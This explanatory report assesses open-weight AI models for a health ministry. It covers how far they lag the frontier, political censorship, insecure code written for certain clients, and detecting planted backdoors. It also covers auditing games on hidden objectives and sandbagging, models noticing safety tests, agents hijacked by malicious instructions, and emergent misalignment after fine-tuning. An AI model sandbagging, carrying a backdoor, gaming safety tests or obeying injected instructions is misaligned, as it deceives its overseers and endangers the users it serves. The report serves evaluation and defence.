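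Lambert's claim is difficult to refute because it concerns qualities that nobody can measure. Raschka's lag of 93 days for K3.1 Pro is much shorter than six months, but Lambert could reply that the scores behind it overstate the model's ability. A fairer check is to take open and closed models with equal scores on well-known tests and give them new tests that no developer has seen. If the open models do just as well, Lambert is wrong about robustness. The evidence so far is mixed. The lags for furniture and hacking are longer than those for general capability, as he would expect, though these tests also cover different subjects. But on AISI's new networks, K3.1 Pro's lag was only about the same as on the general indexes.

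His prediction that Chinese developers will run short of money first is easier to check. He thinks this could happen as soon as late 2026, and that their models would fall further behind three to nine months later. If the gap is still five months at the end of 2027, this prediction will also have been wrong.

### What a lag costs in capability

A lag in months doesn't reveal how much less a model can do. For that, one needs the speed of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures it with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a model is L months behind, its horizon is shorter than the frontier's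 by a factor of

2^(L ÷ 3.6)

The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning they complete tasks of that length half the time. A model six months behind has a horizon about 3 times shorter, or about eight and a half hours. At twelve months behind, the horizon is 10 times shorter, or under three hours. At eighteen months, it is 32 times shorter, or about 50 minutes.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 196 days over the whole period it studied. The Decoder reports that a study by Lyptus Research found horizons for hacking tasks were doubling every 5.7 months.

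| Doubling time | 6 months behind | 12 months behind | 18 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| 4.3 months (METR, since 2023) | 2.6 | 7 | 18 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, hacking) | 2.1 | 4 | 9 |
| 6.5 months (METR, whole period) | 1.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

The calculation assumes that progress is steady and that open-weight models follow the same curve as closed ones, only later. It probably overstates long lags, because progress used to be slower. The best models of March 2025 had horizons of about an hour, whereas the 3.6-month trend implies about 35 minutes, although METR has since added harder tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The factors here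 depend only on the doubling time, so a 10% error would put the twelve-month factor between 8 and 13.

A bigger limitation is that METR's trend covers work whose success is easy to check, and models are weaker at work that needs judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A ministry therefore loses little by using an older model for tasks that the newest models also fail.

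A holder can also make up some of the difference with computing power. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens per task, and 10.5 hours with ten million. On the study's trend, that increase equals ten months of progress. Users of newer models can also use more tokens, so this doesn't close the gap, but it may let an old model do a particular task it otherwise couldn't.

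### Fixed standards and contests

Some tasks have a fixed standard. A summary of a patient's record is good if it gives the right diagnosis, medicines and allergies and includes everything else the next doctor needs. If Kimi K3 writes good summaries in 2026, it will write equally good ones in 2031, however much other models have improved. The ministry first has to check that K3 meets the standard. A time horizon can't show this, because it describes tasks a model completes half the time, and summaries have to be right much more often than that.

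Once a model meets a fixed standard, paying for a stronger one adds little. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both GLM-5.2 and the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The same reasoning applies to referral letters.

Even a fixed standard changes occasionally. Doctors start prescribing new drugs and guidelines change, but a model's own knowledge stops at the end of its training. The ministry can fill much of this gap by giving the model current documents to search.

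Keeping an older model is more troubling when it is used for difficult diagnoses. Suppose the ministry's model catches 80 of every 100 diagnoses that doctors would otherwise miss, and two years later the best model catches 95. The old model works as well as before, but 15 of every 100 of these patients now go without a correct diagnosis they could have had. The ministry's staff would notice this only if they regularly ran newer models on the same test cases.

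In a contest, an old model actually loses value. Suppose the ministry's software contains 100 unknown security flaws, and its model finds 80, which the staff repair. If attackers have a model that finds 50 flaws, and all of them are among the 80, they get nothing. If a newer model lets them find 95, at least 15 of those are still open. The ministry's model is no worse than before, but it now protects the ministry much less. (These numbers, like those for the diagnoses, are invented.)

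Attackers can improve quickly. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks for about $1,000 each. A hospital that takes a few weeks to update its browsers is now at greater risk than it was before such models existed.

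A somewhat weaker model can still help a defender. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. But the article also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A defender with an old copy is worse off whether or not AI helps defenders more than attackers overall.

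The danger also depends on who the ministry's likely opponents are. Criminals can download the same open-weight models as the ministry, so against them the main danger is that the ministry's model becomes outdated. The ministry can avoid this by updating, as long as developers keep publishing new models. A foreign intelligence service may have something better than any open-weight model, which would leave the ministry at a disadvantage even with the newest one. Martin cites an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. The ministry's security staff therefore have perhaps a year to prepare for criminals with the abilities that GPT-6.2 Astra has now.

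### Different schedules for different work

The ministry has little reason to replace all its models on the same schedule. It could keep K3 for summaries and referral letters for years, and replace it only when a test on the ministry's own cases showed enough improvement to justify new approvals and retraining staff. For difficult diagnoses, it could compare K3 with the newest open and closed models every six months and estimate how much patients would benefit from a better one. If the benefit were large, the ministry could send those cases to a closed model with the names removed, and accept the risk that the provider might withdraw the model.

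The ministry needs the newest model it can get, within weeks of its release, for network defence and any other work against an opponent, such as spotting forged prescriptions or negotiating prices with a drug company that has its own AI. For these tasks, a rented closed model may be the better main tool, with an up-to-date open-weight model in reserve.

A rural clinic that runs a small model on a laptop is further behind from the start. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware lagged the frontier by a year or less. On METR's current trend, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete grows tenfold in a year. That gap may not matter for drafting a referral letter, but the clinic shouldn't rely on its laptop to defend the network. The ministry can do that centrally for all its clinics.

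## Whether the weights show if a model is aligned

Each time the ministry replaces a model, it has to decide whether to trust the new one with its patients and computer systems. Supporters of open weights often argue that a holder is well placed to do this:

- Anyone who has the weights can inspect them.
- Inspection reveals how the model tends to behave.
- A holder can therefore know whether the model is aligned.

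For the ministry, an aligned model follows its instructions, gives its doctors honest answers and doesn't write software that exposes patients. The first premise is true and useful, but the second is true of only some faults, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

### What a holder can test and a customer cannot

A customer of a closed model can do little more than send it text and read the replies. The ministry can run as many tests as its machines allow, without the developer seeing the questions. It also knows that the model it tested in March is the one its doctors use in June. Other people's test results also apply to its copy if they tested the same file. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model.

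With the weights, a tester can also separate the model from the developer's filters. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model directly, not through DeepSeek's app. R1 refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In some of these cases, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the task, but its answer was a one-line refusal. There was no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

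A holder can also retrain a copy of the model and see what changes, or record its activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model processes text. Activations can show that a model is handling a prompt unusually even when the answer looks normal.

### Why weights are harder to read than source code

If a loan program is written to reject everyone from one town, its source code must contain a rule that does this, and a careful reviewer can find it. A language model's weights have no single line like this to find, because each behaviour depends on a vast number of weights and each weight contributes to many behaviours. Researchers can sometimes detect tampering from the weights alone, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) has a chapter on the subject, but most methods run the model and measure what happens inside it.

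One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from Inria in Paris, used it to study small models that continued English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But those features did not necessarily control the switch of language, and the researchers had to turn off different ones to suppress it. They also knew the trigger from the start, whereas a ministry examining a new model wouldn't know whether it had one.

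Inspection finds some types of fault more easily than others. If a developer has openly trained a model to express values the ministry doesn't share, plain questions usually expose them. Faults that training introduces by accident turn up if someone happens to test the right situation. Someone may also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Backdoors are the hardest to find because their authors want them to pass tests.

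### Values the ministry does not share

Political censorship in Chinese models is the best-documented example. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 forbid AI services to generate, among other things, content that incites subversion of state power. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no provision in them specifically about publishing weights. But a developer that trains one model for use at home and abroad will impose the same restrictions on foreign users. The model then meets the Chinese regulator's standard of alignment but not that of a ministry that wants frank answers.

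Several groups have measured the effect. CAISI is the US testing centre within the standards agency NIST, whose *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives figures by language for one DeepSeek model, and *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* does the same for a Moonshot model. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI asked Qwen3.8-27B 145 political questions in Chinese. Of these, 113 were politically sensitive, and another AI model judged the answers to 98 of those to be censored.

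| Model | What the testers counted | In Chinese | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Answers that matched misleading Party talking points | 12% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Party talking points the model agreed with | About 26% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Censored answers to sensitive questions | 87% | Not tested |

The rows are not comparable because CAISI used a larger set of questions for Kimi than for DeepSeek, and the figure for Qwen covers only the sensitive questions in Interpretic's set. Interpretic also publishes a version of Qwen with the censorship removed, so it benefits from a high figure, and it doesn't say whether a person checked the judging model's output. For comparison, US models matched the talking points in 2 to 3% of answers in the test of DeepSeek V3.1. A ministry that tested only in English would have underestimated the problem in both DeepSeek and Kimi.

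In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked models from several countries hundreds of political questions. Some Chinese models criticised the Chinese government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited extensive documentation. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, but often endorsed the official position. An endorsement is worse for a user than a refusal, because a refusal at least shows that something is missing.

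A model's political values can affect a health ministry's routine work, even though the ministry will seldom ask about Tibet. Ozerov found that some models inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China into loosely political tasks. OpenAI's most recent image model did this too. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a study that found Party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism. A doctor who asked for a table of vaccination rates by country could get one that left out Taiwan, and might not notice.

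Faults like these are fairly easy to find because a tester can guess what to ask. The weights help show where a fault comes from, but much of the evidence came from asking the model questions and counting its answers.

### Flawed code that nobody seems to have intended

In its main experiment, CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of whom R1 was working for, such as "a financial institution based in Taiwan". The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks. The researchers sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model, and a second AI model scored the code for security. With no description, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the supposed client was an industrial control system in Tibet, the share was 27.2%.

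Those two figures are weaker evidence than they look. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones, compared with about 48 if the baseline also had 250. If the answers are independent, a gap that large would occur by chance in about one comparison in 70. CrowdStrike made 120 comparisons, so one or two such gaps would be unsurprising even if the descriptions had no effect. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong. The scoring model agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 answers, and its mistakes wouldn't produce this pattern unless the same words also influenced the scoring.

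CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association affected unrelated work. Researchers call such side effects of narrow training emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to confirm this explanation.

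Two later studies support the finding that the client's identity can matter. In May 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton (2026) ran more than 2,800 trials on four newer Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same kind of prompt. According to OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), the Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for users who appeared to work for the US government. Booz Allen is a large US government contractor, so it has an interest in the result.

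In October 2026 the company Hirundo repeatedly asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service for different clients. Hirundo then attacked the finished apps instead of relying on another model's opinion of them. At least one standard attack succeeded on 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client.

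Hirundo's measurement is better than CrowdStrike's but covers less. It used one model and one task, chosen from 11 because it had shown the clearest gap. Hirundo also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells repairs for open-weight models. It says its study can't establish whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

A general coding benchmark would miss this fault because it doesn't name a client. The ministry should therefore run its own tests with the system prompt it will use, including its name and country, and compare the results with those for an invented client. Otherwise it can't tell a biased model from one that writes poor code for everyone.

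CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek found another apparently accidental weakness. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents using leading US models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails and stole passwords. The US Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason for some caution about its findings. But CAISI has since reported favourably on a Chinese model, finding that GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated (NIST, 2026). The weakness therefore varies from one developer to another.

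### Planted backdoors and the tools that look for them

None of these studies found a deliberately planted backdoor, but researchers know that planting one is possible because they have done it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave well in ordinary use and badly when a trigger appeared. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that the trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the prompt, so the models passed standard safety tests. The behaviour also survived the usual safety training. Training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could teach a model to hide its trigger better.

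Someone other than the developer could also add a backdoor. Casper and colleagues point out that people often modify and redistribute open-weight models many times, and that any one of them could add something harmful. If the ministry downloads a version of K3 that a stranger has adapted for medicine, it has to trust the stranger as well as Moonshot.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presented research behind a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models without anyone needing to know the trigger in advance. The usual way to plant a backdoor is to add poisoned examples to the training data, and models often memorise some of them. The scanner gets the model to reproduce those examples and searches them for recurring strings of text. It then ranks the strings by how they change the model's outputs and its attention, the mechanism by which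 one part of a text influences the processing of another.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant defensive result but notes that it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. In a test on six models that wrote insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all. It also depends on memorised examples, and in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak traces of these in their own backdoored model.

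Their own method starts with the suspect model and a second public model that they assume is clean. They train the second model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the ordinary behaviour and not the hidden one. They then give both models a wide range of other prompts and score each prompt x by adding up the differences over all layers l:

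s(x) = Σ ‖h_l(x, copy) − h_l(x, suspect)‖

Here h_l stands for a model's activations at layer l. A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way that the copy never learned. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also score high, which gives the investigator a clue to what the trigger is.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way for each suspect model. Each ranking received a score from 0 to 1, which was higher when the relevant groups were nearer the top. The rankings scored 0.48 for a model that quoted the villain Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, 0.40 for a reconstruction of a sleeper agent, and 0.54 for political censorship in Qwen2.5. A random order would have scored between 0.16 and 0.18. An attacker who knew about the method could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

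The results are good for a method that needs no advance knowledge. However, the researchers included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some. The ministry could not be sure that its own collection would contain such prompts.

Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether the model is about to misbehave. In controlled tests on sleeper agents, probes have ranked a misbehaving case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. But researchers had built those models for the tests, and an attacker who knew about a probe could train a model to evade it.

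### What auditors find when someone has hidden something

Auditing games test inspection more realistically, because one team hides something and another has to find it. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in the automatic grader used in its training, and not to admit doing so. Three of four teams found the hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that the three teams' success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the fourth team, which had no samples, failed. An open-weight release normally leaves out the training data, so the ministry, like the fourth team, would have to work without it.

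*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder game run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and the red team gave the three harmless ones odd habits as decoys. The other team, of three or four people, had the weights and 160 person-hours. It identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

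In a second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could also train the models. It got two of the five right, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected by chance. Training on a single correct example was enough to reveal the full ability of both sandbagging models. But training also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Five models and one team are too few to give a reliable success rate. The red team had also trained its models specifically to deceive, so an accidental fault might be easier to find. But a ministry worried about a malicious developer faces much the same problem as the team that examined the models, probably with fewer experts.

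In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a preference for Russia's interests or inventing citations. The agent, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

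| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation plus many varied beginnings forced on the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the model's internals generally did worse than the best text-based methods. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models but lowered it slightly on the hardest ones. Adjusting the models' internals for honesty did harm because it often produced false confessions of faults, which misled the agent.

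Even so, holding the weights is useful, because the best text methods need control that many closed services don't allow. The agent has to remove the conversation format or write the beginning of the model's answer, and a holder can do both. The behaviours were also narrow, and the researchers had added them by fine-tuning, which may make them easier to find than faults from a long training process. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 was far from the best model available even at the time, and a stronger agent might find more.

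A model may also behave differently on private tests if it can tell that it is being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can do this. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to nearly matching US models within a few months. The ministry can partly avoid this problem by testing on old referral letters and real questions from doctors, which look like normal use.

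### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools will not necessarily solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard assumptions in cryptography. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

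Formally, an honest training procedure produces a classifier h. The dishonest one produces a classifier h′ and a key. Given the key, a second procedure turns any application x into a very similar x′ for which

h′(x′) = −h′(x)

where +1 means approval and −1 means rejection. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell h′ from h.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe two main ways to build a backdoor. One works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier behaves normally unless an application contains a valid signature. A tester who can only submit applications has practically no chance of finding one that triggers the backdoor, but someone with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

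The other construction also works against someone who has the weights. Training begins with random numbers, and the dishonest company replaces them with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. It then follows the agreed training method exactly, on the agreed data. To detect the pattern, an auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer in practice. Publishing the training data would not help. To prevent the attack, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or make the company prove that it had chosen them fairly.

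The theorem's construction that hides a backdoor from someone inspecting the weights applies to classifiers made with two simple training methods, not to large language models. It also depends on unproven hardness assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any real language model has an undetectable backdoor, but if the assumptions hold, no test for backdoors can work on every model.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more reassuring result about a common kind of attack, in which the attacker can influence a model only by labelling training examples. The attacker gives a malicious answer to the examples that meet a secret condition, and the training has to learn the condition from the labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the condition too, so the attacker cannot install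 a condition that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which the weights alone don't provide. The result also doesn't cover a developer who changes the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, so it is more reassuring about an outsider who poisons some training data than about a dishonest developer.

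A clean scan is still worth having. Suppose 1% of the models the ministry might download have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoors while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models. The chance that a model with a clean result has a backdoor is

(0.01 × 0.10) ÷ (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.1%

so the scan cuts the risk to a tenth. Now suppose half of all backdoors are of a type the scanner can't distinguish from normal behaviour. It passes 95% of those and 10% of the others, or 52.5% overall, and the chance becomes

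(0.01 × 0.525) ÷ (0.01 × 0.525 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

The scan then removes less than half the risk. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real share of backdoors that scanners miss, because researchers can measure it only for backdoors they planted or already found.

### The same doubts about closed models

A supporter of open weights could reply that closed models may have all these faults, with outsiders unable to see any of them. This is largely right. A customer of a closed model can't read its activations, scan it for triggers or confirm that the provider hasn't changed it. Biased values also aren't limited to Chinese or open-weight models. Uren (2025), in a security newsletter, accused both DeepSeek and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, of following the party line.

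But the reply shows only that an outsider can check an open-weight model better than a closed one. That check may still not be good enough. The developer of a closed model can also investigate it more thoroughly than the ministry can investigate K3, because the developer has the training data and knows how the training went, but the customer has to trust the developer to look for faults and report them honestly. If the ministry has equal reason to trust both developers and the models perform equally well, it should prefer the model that outsiders can examine.

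### What an isolated network does not stop

If the ministry blocks all outgoing connections, a faulty model can't send patient records to anyone. But Lambert, quoted by Willison, notes in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that many companies refuse to use Chinese models even though they know that weights alone can't reveal anything to their makers. Without the training data, these companies can't rule out that a model might add backdoors to the code it writes or influence their business in subtler ways.

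Isolation doesn't address these worries, because people take a model's output and use it elsewhere. Suppose the isolated model writes a website where patients can see their test results, and the code has the flaw that Hirundo found, which lets any logged-in user read everyone's records. Once the ministry puts the website online, strangers can copy the records even though the model has never had an internet connection.

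The ministry can protect itself by treating code the model writes like work from an unknown contractor. Staff who didn't request the code should review it and attack the finished website before patients use it. These checks are meant to find flaws in the code, so they work just as well whether a flaw came from a backdoor, an accident or bad programming.

Advice is harder to check, because a doctor often asks for it when unsure of the answer. The ministry could send a sample of cases to a second model from a different developer and have specialists review those where the two models' answers differ. This would catch many faults that only one model has, but not those that both share, so specialists should also review some cases where the answers match.

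## Whether a holder can change how the model behaves

If the ministry finds a fault when it checks Kimi K3, it can retrain its copy without asking the developer. Several organisations have already retrained Chinese open-weight models to change their political values, a process researchers call realignment. They largely succeeded in changing the behaviour they targeted, but it is much harder to know what else the retraining changed, or what it left unchanged in situations nobody tested.

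### What retraining usually changes

Fine-tuning works well for changing a model's tone, what it refuses and what position it states on a subject. Post-training gave the model most of these habits, so more post-training can usually replace them. If the ministry wants K3 to discuss abortion frankly, it can collect examples of frank answers, train the model on them and count how often the new version still evades the question. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly describes the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 as neither a mask that comes off nor a fixed part of the model's nature.

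Retraining is less dependable for dispositions that appear only in situations nobody has tested. For instance, a model might hide its mistakes when a long task goes wrong. If the ministry doesn't know about this fault, it can't write examples to correct it and has to hope that training on known faults fixes it too.

A small experiment suggests that this hope can fail even for closely related faults. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) describes a small trainable component added to models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights to make them favour facts that political training had suppressed. The test covered 31 facts on subjects such as Tibet and Tiananmen. The component learned every fact used in its training, but corrected only 11 to 39% of those held back. It had fewer than 800,000 trainable values, so retraining the whole model might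 carry over better to facts outside the training set. Still, a ministry that corrects a model's answers about one vaccine should also check its answers about other vaccines.

### R1 1776

In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on some 40,000 prompts about them. In an example from eWeek, the original model answered a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price by reciting Beijing's position, while R1 1776 analysed the likely effects.

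On its model page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity says it tested the new version on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and AI judges to look for evasive or sanitised answers. It also ran mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, on which R1 1776 did about as well as the original. This is reasonable evidence that Perplexity removed the censorship it was looking for without making the model less capable. But Perplexity chose both the training topics and the test, and an outsider might have chosen different ones.

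In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, outside researchers (Rager and colleagues, 2025) searched automatically for subjects that models refuse to discuss. A smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights, seldom refused at full precision, but when they quantised it, they could again get refusals that followed the Party line. The ministry should therefore test the exact version it will run.

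A test's result also depends on which answers it counts. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) sorts the answers of models that describe photographs into open endorsement of the official view, euphemism and deflection, and a test that counted only refusals would miss all three.

### The realignment of Qwen

The 2026 work at Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London is a more thorough attempt. Before training Thomson on law and tax, Chen and colleagues realigned two Qwen models and called the results Snowdon. Silverman's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* explains the method in general terms. The team found patterns in the model's activations that accompanied unwanted behaviour, then searched for changes to the weights that weakened those patterns and did little else. Finally, it trained the model to prefer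 answers that followed a written constitution.

The main target was narrow. FriendliAI, a company that hosts the smaller Snowdon model, reports that the search for those patterns used 866 topics in Chinese politics, society and international relations. To measure success, the team gave both models 80 prompts on contested subjects, and five AI judges graded each answer on criteria such as balance and critical analysis. Both models gained about 75 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Average accuracy on 18 general benchmarks changed by no more than a point, and the share of unsafe requests the models refused fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

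When the team used a simpler version of the same weight edit on the smaller model, refusals of unsafe requests fell from 98.5% to 73.2%. Testing only the political answers would have missed this drop, because both versions appeared to work by that measure.

The team used the political score to help choose its final models, which probably inflates the result a little but can't explain a gain of 75 points. Chen and colleagues also report other tests of the larger model, which raise a more serious concern.

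| Score (%) | Original Qwen3.5-397B | After realignment | Finished Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Safety under adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |

Realignment lowered the larger model's score by 17 points in adversarial testing and by more than 24 in robustness, which includes whether a model notices that a question lacks information it needs. Later training recovered most of both losses. The reassuring figure of 0.8 points came from a different test, which the team ran with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off. The smaller model lost less than two points on either measure, so realignment doesn't always do this much damage. But a ministry that realigned the larger model and ran only the refusal test would have missed these losses.

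The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* quotes a description of the model as "ethically and politically de-biased and safe to use". Chen and colleagues more cautiously call alignment to the constitution an aspiration and do not claim that the model always follows it.

### What a passed test proves

Lin and colleagues state that, for all such results, success on the evaluated behaviours doesn't establish that other unwanted behaviours are gone. They add that hidden backdoors may also remain.

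A perfect score shows how the model behaves in the tested situations. To conclude anything about other situations, the ministry must also assume that the model behaves much the same way in them, and the test can't justify that assumption.

CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet. Retraining R1 to answer every question about Tibet fairly might also fix the code, since both faults may come from the same political training, or it might leave the code unchanged. The political tests for R1 1776 and Snowdon couldn't show which had happened, because they cover what a model writes about politics, not the code it writes when a prompt mentions Tibet.

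Statistics can help within T. Suppose the ministry draws 1,000 questions at random from those its doctors really ask, and the retrained model answers all of them well. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.997^1000 ≈ 5%

so the ministry can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. With two million questions a year, that still allows for up to 6,000 bad answers. The calculation also stops applying if the doctors begin to use the model differently, for example as an agent that orders medicines.

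A larger and stricter test narrows U but can't remove it. FriendliAI describes a second test for Snowdon with 121,900 adversarial prompts, based on 1,219 policies derived from the constitution. An answer that seemed balanced to the judges in the smaller test could fail this one by omitting a legal qualification.

### When retraining does harm

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if the new examples are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained a small Llama 2 model on an ordinary set of instructions and helpful answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from under 1% to about 16%. A ministry that fine-tunes a model to write better referral letters could therefore also make it more likely to answer harmful requests, such as how to poison someone.

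The side effects of retraining depend on the method. A study of seven models in law and medicine, summarised on the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications* page, found that training on example answers shifted a model's other behaviour the most. Training on preferences between pairs of answers shifted it less and could recover some lost ability. The study found no remedy that worked for every model.

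Narrow training on bad examples can also make a model misbehave in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. An open-weight Qwen model with the same training gave them about 5% of the time.

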